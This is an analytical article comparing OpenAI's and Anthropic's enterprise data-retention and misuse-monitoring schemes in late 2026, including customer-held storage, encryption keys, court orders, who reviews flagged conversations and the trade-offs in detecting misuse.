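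Private Retention may offer less protection than the storage option OpenAI previewed in August. OpenAI wrote then that customers would control the keys and that its staff would have no copies. For Private Retention, it promises encryption but doesn't specify whose keys protect the logs. The legal exception also seems to conflict with the August promise, because OpenAI's staff couldn't review text that only the customer could unlock. The exception may cover only certain images, which OpenAI handles separately. Otherwise, OpenAI must either be able to decrypt at least some of the logs or get the customer's help. OpenAI lets customers manage their own keys through Enterprise Key Management, but it describes that feature as covering data that API features save in order to work, which it distinguishes from monitoring logs.

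### When OpenAI can withdraw ZDR

A business with ZDR can't choose freely between the two forms. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers, if it notifies them in writing, and then move those customers to Private Retention. As described, this right doesn't depend on any suspicion of misuse.

OpenAI can also impose an arrangement called Safety Retention when "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It may then keep conversations that its classifiers flag, and its employees may read them. This is fairly close to Anthropic's June rule, which let approved reviewers open flagged conversations. But Anthropic stored all the text and applied the rule to every ZDR customer that wanted the new models, while Safety Retention covers only flagged text from customers that OpenAI has notified.

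Anthropic publishes a list of the models that require data retention, while OpenAI notifies customers individually. A bank can look up whether ordinary ZDR covers a Claude model, but its ZDR on an OpenAI model depends on whether OpenAI has sent it a notice. Outsiders can't tell how many customers have received one.

Astra is the most obvious candidate for such restrictions. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified it as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, a model at that level can find new vulnerabilities and use them to attack many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI's documentation on data controls doesn't tie PSP to Astra or any other named model, so a company planning to use Astra should ask which arrangement it will get.

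### Exclusions

PSP is for eligible enterprise and API customers. Axios reported that users of ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans keep their existing data settings. ZDR never covered those plans. PSP doesn't cover ordinary API customers either. OpenAI keeps their prompts and responses in monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs the data to protect its services or other people. OpenAI therefore keeps a typical business's data for about as long as Anthropic does.

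OpenAI also makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. American law requires the company to report such material when it is apparent. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them, keeps any image its classifier flags and has a person review it, even under ZDR or Private Retention. The classifier could therefore flag a children's hospital's medical photograph by mistake, and an OpenAI employee might look at it. OpenAI notes that other frontier model developers have the same reporting duty, so Anthropic presumably needs a similar exception.

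OpenAI also lists some API features that store data whatever the customer's ZDR setting, including batch processing, uploaded files and its hosted agents. Anthropic's API rejects new batches from customers whose data is in their own storage under EFS, which is less convenient but makes it harder to leave data with Anthropic by accident.

Private Retention covers even less of the API than ZDR does. Only three of the services on OpenAI's list qualify, and two of those handle ordinary requests to its models. Live voice and image generation qualify for ZDR but not for Private Retention. A company that runs a voice assistant on OpenAI's models could therefore have trouble if it lost ZDR on the model it uses.

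### PSP and EFS side by side

The table compares both forms of PSP with EFS for customers who store their own data, as the products stood in late November 2026.

| | EFS with customer storage | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Customer, on Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage | Customer, on Amazon S3 or Azure | OpenAI |
| What they store | Apparently every conversation | Referred interactions and a sample | Flagged content and a sample |
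| For how long | Probably at least 30 days | 30 days | Probably up to 30 days |
| Who controls the keys | The cloud provider, or the customer if it opts in | OpenAI, jointly with the customer if it opts in | Customer, under the August plan; not specified since |
| What the AI company learns | What the customer reports back; anything more is unclear | Category and severity of an alert | Category and severity of an alert |
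| Who reviews flagged text | Customer's staff | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, from their own records; OpenAI if the law requires it |
| Which customers qualify | Organisations that Anthropic finds eligible | Approved API customers with their own storage | Customers that OpenAI notifies |
| Status | Public beta, with phased admission | Phased rollout since 22 September | Available to the customers OpenAI notifies |

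In August, Gogia said the companies disagreed about evidence, with Anthropic wanting enough text to investigate a case and OpenAI wanting to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. That fairly described Anthropic's June rule, but it no longer held once Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September.

The two systems are therefore much more alike than their names suggest. OpenAI uses the term "zero data retention" for an arrangement that can leave 30 days of records in a customer's storage, and Anthropic defended "retention" over the summer before building something similar. In both systems, the company's software still has to read the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* pointed out that neither company had published an independent audit of its design by early September.

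Some companies may choose based on where they already keep their files. In late November, a bank on Microsoft's cloud could store PSP records there but not EFS data, and the reverse was true for a company on Google Cloud.

The amount of text each system saves matters more for detection. EFS should be better at catching an attack split into innocent-looking pieces, because it has all the pieces to compare. PSP should expose less text if someone breaks into the customer's storage. The size of each advantage depends on how much PSP refers and samples. OpenAI could measure the loss in detection by running PSP on a full record of past traffic from ordinary customers, whose conversations it already keeps, and counting the attacks PSP misses.

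The companies also describe different roles for themselves after an alert. OpenAI can use the alert to decide whether to act against a customer. The customer can investigate in its own systems and appeal, and may choose to share the relevant conversations in support. Under EFS, the customer's staff investigate and then report to Anthropic. A security-testing firm whose flagged work was legitimate might prefer Anthropic's approach, because OpenAI could restrict its account before anyone had read what its employees wrote.

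## Is customer-held storage the same as zero data retention?

OpenAI and Anthropic both use "zero data retention" (ZDR) for arrangements that can leave weeks of conversations in a customer's storage. Whether the name is fair depends on what the customer wanted. A law firm may want no record of a conversation to exist anywhere, while a bank may only want to be sure that nobody outside the bank holds or reads the record.

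Whether a stored copy exists, who stores it, who can decrypt it and who may read it are separate questions. Under the June rule, Anthropic's systems could decrypt every conversation Anthropic held, but its policy let only a few approved reviewers open one, and only on limited grounds. A company can rewrite such a policy, as Anthropic did with its help page, but changing the policy wouldn't let it read an encrypted file without the key.

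| | Legacy ZDR | June rule | EFS with customer storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a stored copy exist? | Only if the customer chooses to keep one | Yes, for 30 days | Yes, as a condition of using the models |
| Who stores it? | Nobody, or the customer | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer |
| Who can decrypt it? | Anthropic has nothing to decrypt | The company that stores it | The customer and the monitoring software, plus the cloud provider if it manages the key |
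| Who may read it? | Classifiers, while Anthropic handles the request | Automated systems, and approved reviewers after a flag | The monitoring software and the customer's staff |

The last column applies to customers who use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with automated review. The table leaves out conversations that a classifier has flagged, which Anthropic may be able to keep under all three arrangements.

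### Two meanings of "zero"

Anthropic announced EFS as a way to combine "the privacy of zero data retention" with better detection of misuse. Its developer documentation is more precise, stating that under EFS "not stored" means "not stored by Anthropic".

Customer-held storage is close to what zero data retention (ZDR) always meant, and EFS can count as ZDR by Anthropic's own definition. The Legacy ZDR promise covers only Anthropic, so a customer could always keep its own logs. The promise also covers only data stored "at rest", which excludes data held in memory. For example, if a customer uses prompt caching, which avoids processing the same long prompt twice, Anthropic holds a processed form of the prompt in memory until the cache expires.

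Before EFS had a name, Popular AI (2026) argued in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a compulsory copy is different from getting rid of it, and that the reported plan gave companies custody of their data but not ZDR. The article is right about what changed. A company with Legacy ZDR can choose to keep no record at all, but a company on EFS can't, because the monitoring software needs past conversations to compare.

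Anthropic's own wording is also inconsistent. On its help page about Covered Models, Anthropic describes EFS as an option to keep "retained monitoring data" in the customer's cloud, but on another page it describes keeping the same files as zero retention. Its developer documentation once listed two arrangements, ZDR and HIPAA readiness. It now lists "Legacy ZDR" and "EFS ZDR" separately, and a new reader could easily take the second for an updated version of the first.

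Journalists interpreted the label differently. According to Willing's headline, Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement. TechRadar's headline, *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, is more accurate because it specifies "by Anthropic". The Stack described the arrangement best, writing that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

The difference is clearest for companies with the temporary waiver, which gives them ZDR on the Fable models until they move to EFS. They can use Fable today without anyone storing a copy of their data, so they lose privacy when the move to EFS creates one. Companies that accepted 30-day retention in June gain privacy from the same move, because they will hold the copy instead of Anthropic.

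A separate objection is that the provider's software still reads the conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes "our employees can't see it" from "our systems can't see it", and describes privacy as strongest when the provider cannot access the data at all. Legacy ZDR doesn't offer that either, since Claude has to read a request to answer it and classifiers check it during processing. Under EFS, the software can also return to a conversation days later and compare it with others.

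The extra time matters if someone breaks in. Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 requests a day, and an intruder has access to the systems that handle them for two hours. Under Legacy ZDR, the intruder could copy the requests that passed through during those hours:

10,000 × 2 ÷ 24 ≈ 833 requests

If the hospital also stores 30 days of conversations and the intruder reaches that storage, another 300,000 requests are at risk. Customer-held storage does limit the damage to one customer, since an intruder in the hospital's storage finds only the hospital's data. Under the June rule, a single break-in at Anthropic could have exposed many customers. The exception is an intruder who takes over the monitoring software, which has permission to read the files of every customer it monitors.

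EFS is best described as zero retention by Anthropic and compulsory retention by the customer. The ZDR label is fair to buyers who only wanted the AI company to stop holding their data, but misleading to those who wanted no record to exist.

### What a customer's own key protects

Anthropic's detailed published rules for customer-managed keys cover data that Anthropic stores itself. The details may differ for files in a customer's own account, but the monitoring software can decrypt the text in both cases.

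Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* gives the policy that a customer must attach to a key held in Amazon's key service. The policy lets a named Anthropic role (an identity that a program uses to prove what it may do) both encrypt and decrypt. While the policy is in place, the key doesn't stop Anthropic's systems from reading anything they could read before. Anthropic also warns administrators to copy the role's identifier only from its own page, since a criminal could send them a false one by email or chat.

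The key protects against someone who steals a disk or backup, and against a cloud employee who can reach the files but isn't allowed to use the key. Being able to cut off access matters most when Anthropic stores the data, because a customer that keeps the files in its own account can delete them or change who has access.

If a customer disables its key, Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*. The delay occurs because Anthropic's systems cache recently used keys, and requests already in progress may still succeed during that hour. If the customer deletes the key, Anthropic can never recover the data.

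In June, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* warned that disabling a key made the data permanently inaccessible, "with no backout path". AWS's *Enable and disable keys* calls disabling temporary and easy to undo. AWS runs the key service, so it is the better authority on whether a disabled key can be re-enabled, and Anthropic's current page warns of unrecoverable data only for deletion. A company should still test disabling a key on unimportant data first. It should also choose its key carefully, because it can't remove or replace a key after attaching it, and the key protects only data written afterwards.

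Withdrawing the key has no effect on material that Anthropic has set aside for an investigation. Anthropic encrypts that material again with a key other than the customer's, so that the investigation can continue without the customer's permission. Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, which describes a service that tells customers when Anthropic employees view their data, promises the customer a record each time Anthropic does this.

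Customers can't rely on their key logs to count how often anyone reads their data, because the cache lets Anthropic open several conversations after a single logged use of the key. Access Transparency is a better record of human reading. It lists each view by an employee, with the employee's department and a reason but no name, and entries can take two business days to arrive. Automated reading leaves no entry, so software may have read all of the content even if the list is empty.

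An EFS customer who attaches a first key on Anthropic's own platform automatically gets Access Transparency. The customer can use its list to check one of Anthropic's main promises. With automated review, the list should contain no views by employees, and even one would be a reason to call Anthropic. Customers on Bedrock, Foundry and the Google-managed version don't have this service, though Amazon and Google have their own transparency controls.

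### Court orders

The clearest example of the legal risk in storing conversations is the 2025 order that made OpenAI preserve chat logs in the New York Times' copyright suit. The order did not cover customers with zero data retention, because a preservation order only stops a company from deleting data it has, and OpenAI had stored none of theirs.

The court issued the order in May 2025. On 9 October, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, and the court later required it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

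EFS should protect customers against a preservation order directed at Anthropic, as long as Anthropic has no copy. But it makes it easier to demand the conversations from the customer. In American civil cases, a party must hand over relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and a subpoena can require a company that isn't a party to do the same. Conversations in a bank's own cloud account, for example, are plainly in the bank's possession.

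Say a bank dismisses an employee, who sues and asks for every prompt in which her managers discussed her. If the bank has Legacy ZDR and keeps no logs, it has none to hand over. If it uses EFS, the recent conversations are still in its storage. Once the bank expects the lawsuit, it has to stop deleting the relevant conversations, even if its storage normally erases them after 30 days. Deleting the encryption key at that point would destroy evidence, and a court could penalise the bank for it.

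But holding the data also helps the customer, whose own lawyers receive the demand and can object to it or withhold privileged material. Under the June rule, the demand might have gone to Anthropic, which would know much less about which conversations were confidential.

It is less clear whether someone suing Anthropic could obtain the logs in a customer's account. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had addressed this. The answer would probably depend on whether Anthropic has "control" of the logs. Some American courts ask whether a party has a legal right to the documents. Federal courts in New York, where the Times case is being fought, generally also accept a practical ability to get them. A plaintiff could argue that Anthropic has this ability because its software can read the files. Anthropic could answer that it has permission to read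 them only for safety monitoring and that the customer can withdraw this permission at any time. Anthropic's position seems stronger, but EFS customers have no ruling to rely on.

### What Anthropic may keep under any arrangement

Anthropic's right to keep flagged conversations for up to two years comes from a section of its developer documentation called "Retention regardless of arrangement". The section applies even to customers with zero data retention or HIPAA readiness, and it also covers data that the law requires Anthropic to keep.

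The section doesn't mention EFS, but Anthropic calls customer-held storage "EFS ZDR", so on a literal reading the exception for ZDR customers includes it. Pogorelec reported an assurance that only the customer keeps a copy. That assurance probably covers ordinary conversations, while the exception covers flagged ones. If so, the customer and Anthropic would each hold a copy of a flagged conversation.

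A flag can also affect more than one request. Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, which covers its coding tool Claude Code, applies the two-year limit to the inputs and outputs of a flagged session. A programmer's session can run for hours and include much of a company's source code, so one false alarm could preserve a lot of harmless material.

Anthropic says it rarely preserves content beyond the normal period, giving the example of a safety review that confirms severely harmful content. It says preservation ordinarily follows human review, though an automated system can also start it. The two published reasons for preserving content are an investigation of a policy violation and a child safety report. This suggests that Anthropic rarely uses its right to keep flagged data, but it hasn't published how often it does so, and the retention clause doesn't require a human to confirm the flag.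 A company that chooses EFS because it wants no copy at Anthropic should ask for a written answer on whether the two-year clause applies.

Anthropic also keeps some records of how an account is used. Its Activity Feed, which lists events such as API calls and administrators' actions, goes back six years.

### Independent checks

Customers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had published no independent audit of EFS by early September, and neither its retention documentation from early December nor Pogorelec's report on the beta cites one. The white paper Anthropic linked in June was its own description of how it protects data it holds, and wasn't about EFS. Anthropic also says it regularly tests its security programme, but doesn't name an outside tester.

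Anthropic offers one check that customers can carry out themselves. A beta feature adds each Access Transparency event to a signed log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Customers can verify the log on their own computers, so they could detect whether Anthropic later altered or removed an entry, but they could not detect a viewing of their data that Anthropic's tools never recorded.

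An outside auditor could check what customers can't see. The most useful checks would be whether Anthropic deletes its copy after the transfer and whether the monitoring software keeps summaries of what it has read.

### A law firm, a hospital and a bank

A law firm can use the Fable models without letting Anthropic's reviewers read privileged conversations, which the June rule didn't allow. But the firm must now include the stored conversations when it responds to a demand for documents.

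A hospital gains control over where the patient details in its prompts are stored and becomes responsible for securing them. It still needs a health-privacy agreement with Anthropic or its cloud provider, because Claude has to process those details to answer.

A bank probably gains the most, because it already has to store and supervise large amounts of confidential data. EFS lets it treat Claude's conversations the same way, using its own keys and having its own staff decide who may read them.

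## Does monitoring still work when customers review the alerts?

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with automated review, the customer, such as a bank, reads its own flagged conversations and decides whether an alert is serious. Under the June rule, reviewers approved by Anthropic made that judgement, and AWS told Bedrock customers at launch that Anthropic required human review as well as retention. In September, Anthropic still believed that a person looking at a flag "adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives".

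Handling misuse takes more than reading the flagged conversation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the five steps the company's investigators follow. The table shows who can do each step for a customer on Anthropic's own platform.

| Step | June rule | EFS with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Detect suspicious activity | Automated systems, Anthropic's staff and outside tips | Automated systems and outside tips |
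| Investigate it | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer's staff |
| Work out who is responsible | Anthropic, which can compare other cases | The customer, from its own records |
| Stop it | Anthropic bans the account | The customer cancels a key or suspends an employee; Anthropic can still ban the account |
| Improve the safeguards | Anthropic learns from what its reviewers read | Anthropic learns from customers' reports and from other accounts |

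### What Anthropic learns from an alert

Abdullahi noted that customers report back to Anthropic after investigating an alert. But neither the September announcement nor Anthropic's help page on Covered Models requires this report, sets a deadline for it or gives a penalty for ignoring an alert. The terms customers accept when they join the beta may do so.

On its own platform, Anthropic runs the software that creates the alerts, so it could at least count them. It hasn't disclosed whether its staff see a count, a category or nothing. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, where the cloud provider runs the monitoring, Anthropic may not learn of an alert until the customer reports it.

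OpenAI learns the category and severity of each alert, so it could notice that a customer had received ten severe alerts and answered none. Anthropic could do the same without seeing any text if its software reported which alerts were still open.

The terms Google Cloud published before EFS are a precedent for such a rule. Google Cloud employees may ask a customer to explain a flagged prompt, and a customer that fails to address the behaviour can lose access. That gives customers a reason to answer, but it only works if the provider knows about the flag.

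### Why detection could improve

Customer review works best when a key has been stolen. Suppose someone starts using the key for a retailer's stock-control program to ask Claude how to break into servers. An Anthropic reviewer could read the requests but wouldn't know whether the retailer had hired security testers or lent the key to another team. The retailer's staff can look up who holds the key, ask them, and cancel it within minutes. Some of the stolen keys in Anthropic's September cases worked for weeks, so quick confirmation could prevent a lot of damage.

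Relying on customers to review alerts assumes that someone is on duty. A large bank has security staff working through the night, while a software company with 30 employees may not open a weekend alert until Monday.

More companies may also accept monitoring if their own staff review the alerts, and this could outweigh weaker review. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 companies would each have one serious case of misuse a year, and that 50 would accept the June rule while 90 would accept EFS. If Anthropic's reviewers caught 80% of the cases on monitored models and customers caught 60%, reviewers would catch 40 cases under the June rule and 54 under EFS.

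| | June rule | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that accept monitoring | 50 | 90 |
| Cases caught | 40 | 54 |
| Cases missed at these companies | 10 | 36 |
| Cases missed at all 100 companies, if the others use unmonitored models | 60 | 46 |

In this example, EFS catches more misuse even though customers are worse at reviewing alerts. But the benefit depends on what the other companies would have done without EFS. If they would have had the same misuse on an unmonitored model, EFS reduces missed cases from 60 to 46. If staying off the Fable models would have prevented that misuse, EFS increases missed cases from 10 to 36.

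A thief with a company's key can use any model the key gives access to, so ordinary crime would probably happen even without access to a Mythos-class model, but an attack that requires such a model would not. Wider acceptance is therefore a good argument for EFS where the danger is ordinary crime, and a weaker one where the danger comes from the new models' extra abilities.

### Why detection could get worse

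Customers may ignore alerts if most of them are false. Suppose the software checks a million accounts in a week, and 100 of them involve real misuse. It catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent accounts, which is about 1,000:

90 ÷ (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

Although the software is wrong about very few accounts, only about one alert in twelve is real. After clearing eleven innocent colleagues, an analyst may not look very hard at the next alert.

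Thorough investigations are also expensive. If each takes an analyst a week at $75 an hour, it costs $3,000, and the company spends about $36,000 for every real case it finds. A bank would gladly pay that to stop someone stealing its clients' records. But if a thief is using the bank's key to attack strangers, the strangers suffer most of the harm, and the bank can cancel the key and close the case at almost no cost. The victims may then never hear of the attack, and Anthropic can't check whether the thief is using other accounts.

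Reporting misuse to Anthropic is also risky for a customer, because it means admitting a security failure to a supplier that can cut off its access. Banking and healthcare companies are used to such admissions because rules already require them to report some breaches, but an attempted attack on someone else may not count as a breach at the customer.

The customer may also be responsible for the misuse. A company can deal with a dishonest analyst by having a second team check the alerts. That doesn't help if senior managers approved the activity, because the alerts go to people who work for them. Under the June rule, an outsider could have read the conversation. Anthropic's approval process should make such cases rare, but no check inside the customer's company can fully replace an outside reviewer.

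The only published case of misuse on a Mythos-class model comes from Anthropic's review of activity disrupted up to August 2026. It involved illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. An account holder who does this deliberately has no reason to report it. Anthropic did not include distillation among its examples of what EFS looks for, though the list wasn't exhaustive. One case is too few to show how common the problem is among approved businesses.

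Some customers will also lack the knowledge to judge an alert. A delivery company's security team can recognise a stolen password, but it may have nobody who can tell a harmless biology question from a dangerous one. Anthropic can employ specialists and use them for every customer.

**Patterns across customers.** Suppose four companies each have three suspicious requests in their records, all from the same intruder. If the odds of misuse start at about 1 to 100,000 and each request triples them, each company sees odds of 27 to 100,000, which are probably too low to prompt a follow-up. An investigator who knew that all twelve requests came from one person would see odds of about 5 to 1.

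None of the four companies can see the others' conversations. Anthropic's software reads each customer's files, so it could compare the conversations on its own platform, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether it does. In an endorsement in Anthropic's announcement, Cognition, which makes software engineering agents, promised that "customer data and identities never leave our side". If that is literally true, Anthropic would find it hard to recognise one of Cognition's users elsewhere.

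Amazon and Google monitor their own versions, so no single company has the conversations from every platform. This division predates EFS, since Amazon had already stopped sharing Bedrock conversations with Anthropic.

Anthropic also loses information it could use to improve its classifiers. After studying the 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, it updated its classifiers to detect the most dangerous users. But it does not use EFS conversations to train models or classifiers, according to Pogorelec. If bank employees kept setting off false alarms by asking how fraudsters work, for example, Anthropic would have to rely on the banks' reports to correct the problem.

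Customer review probably speeds up the response to stolen keys but weakens the response to a dishonest customer. Its effect on attacks that involve several customers depends mostly on whether the software can compare those customers' activity, and less on who reads the alerts.

### Safeguards that don't depend on customers

Real-time classifiers can still block a request before Claude answers it, no matter who stores the conversation. Anthropic says its Usage Policy and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic from companies with the temporary waiver, and the same is very likely true of EFS.

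Anthropic can ban an account under its Usage Policy, but it needs evidence of a violation. If it can't read the stored text, it has to rely on requests flagged in real time, records of account activity, tips and the customer's own report. A ban is a serious threat to a company that has built products on Claude, but only for misuse that Anthropic finds out about.

Anthropic's eligibility checks for EFS make it less likely that a customer is a criminal, but they can't prevent someone from stealing an honest customer's key.

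### Verified cybersecurity work on Bedrock

Anthropic checks customers much more closely if they want to use Claude for advanced security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out a scheme in which approved professionals can use its most capable models with fewer interruptions from its safeguards. There are three levels:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks.
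- **Red Team Access** covers authorised attempts to break into systems, with up to 75 users per organisation.
- **Specialized Access** covers authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applicants together with the US government.

Anthropic requires everyone in the programme to accept data retention, except organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. Those organisations can use every model in the programme under zero data retention (ZDR), but only for internal work. On Amazon Bedrock, the programme is open only to customers who qualify for EFS.

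In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic explained that the programme requires human review of automated flags by default, and that Bedrock did not yet support this. Anthropic therefore limited the programme on Bedrock to organisations that had an exemption for Fable 5.1 and so did not need human review.

This makes sense if Anthropic treats careful vetting as a substitute for review. But the programme also relaxes the classifiers that block dangerous requests. A member with ZDR therefore has weaker blocking than an ordinary customer, and Anthropic has no stored record to search if something goes wrong.

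Anthropic compensates with stricter security. Members must use multi-factor authentication, and their API keys must expire within seven days, so a stolen key could not keep working for three weeks, as one did in Anthropic's September cases. From 15 December, even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. A company that wants to build a defensive security product for its own customers must keep data retention on, which suggests that Anthropic trusts its vetting less when people it hasn't checked can use the product.

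The October explanation also makes the comparison with the June rule less clear. AWS's documentation allows its employees to read flagged conversations on Bedrock, yet Anthropic wrote that Bedrock didn't support reviewing flags. Perhaps AWS employees could read a conversation when necessary but didn't routinely check every flag. If so, some Bedrock customers' conversations were stored for 30 days and monitored automatically, but nobody routinely reviewed the flags. EFS may have added a reviewer for those customers.

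It is also unclear whether Bedrock customers in the EFS beta can already use it to join the programme. In early December, Anthropic still said that route would open once EFS was available.

### The temporary ZDR offer

Since 1 September, a waiver from Anthropic has let eligible customers use the Fable models internally under ZDR until they can move to EFS. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts organisations that qualify, and others can apply through a form. The makers of some products built on Claude can extend the waiver to their own business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic says the waiver is available "for a limited time" but gives no end date.

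The gap in monitoring has been long. The June rule had been in force for 84 days when Anthropic announced the waiver, though nobody could use the models for nearly three weeks of that time. Another 83 days passed before the EFS beta opened on 23 November. In early December, the waiver was still available and also covered Fable 5.2, a newer model that Anthropic considered capable enough to need retention.

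EFS can't fill this gap afterwards. If a company with the waiver switches to EFS in December, EFS will have no record of the company's conversations from October. Anthropic may have kept individual requests that a classifier flagged, but there would be little else to search for a newly discovered kind of attack.

Offering a waiver fits the claim that retention is useful much better than it fits Anthropic's August statement that retention was essential. Carefully chosen exemptions could still be consistent with that statement, since a bank using Claude internally is easier to vet than a product with thousands of unknown users. But the best reason for applying the June rule to approved customers was that criminals can steal their keys, and a waiver doesn't make a key harder to steal. Anthropic could have addressed this by requiring short-lived keys, as it does in its cybersecurity programme,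 but its published terms for the waiver don't require them.

### No published detection rates

Anthropic's announcement of EFS, its help pages and Pogorelec's account of the beta contain no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Anthropic called the system "state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use" in its launch post for Fable 5.1, which Willing quoted. That post came out almost three months before the beta opened and contained no figures to support the claim. In September, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* also found technical details scarce for both companies' systems.

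The misuse cases that Anthropic published in September can't show whether monitoring works when customers review the alerts, because they end in August, before any customer had EFS. Later reports will be hard to interpret. If Anthropic describes fewer cases from EFS customers, those customers may have less misuse, the software may miss it, or the customers may not report it.

A fair test would be independent of customers' reports. Anthropic could hire testers to imitate misuse from consenting customers' accounts, without warning the staff who handle alerts. It could then publish how many attempts the software flagged, how many flags the staff investigated and how long they took. Running the same attempts on accounts with ordinary retention would show how Anthropic's reviewers compare. Customers could add the share of their alerts outside the test that were false, which would help other companies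 decide how many analysts they need.

### A voluntary rule under commercial pressure

Anthropic wrote the June rule itself, so it could also decide when to waive it. On a pessimistic reading, this is how voluntary safety rules fail. Under pressure from large customers and a rival, Anthropic was offering ZDR again within twelve weeks, before its replacement was ready. Companies that didn't qualify still had to accept 30-day retention, so a customer's terms depended on its value and bargaining power as well as the risk it posed.

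On a more favourable reading, the pressure improved the rule, since a rule protects nobody if every customer rejects it and moves to a model without it. Anthropic kept retention as the default. EFS gives customers control of the data and the review, but it still looks for patterns across requests, which Legacy ZDR never did. OpenAI built a similar system, so a customer who leaves Anthropic to avoid this monitoring may also find it at OpenAI.

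The favourable reading explains EFS well, but not the waiver, since Anthropic could have kept the June rule until November. Some customers would have waited or used Opus, and others might have gone to OpenAI. EFS was designed to serve the rule's purpose, but for almost three months Anthropic put sales ahead of that purpose when the two conflicted.

An end date would have made the waiver easier to defend. Anthropic could have promised in September that each customer's waiver would expire on a fixed day unless the customer had moved to EFS, and published the number of organisations that still had one. This would have given customers a reason to finish the move and let outsiders check whether the temporary waivers were becoming permanent.
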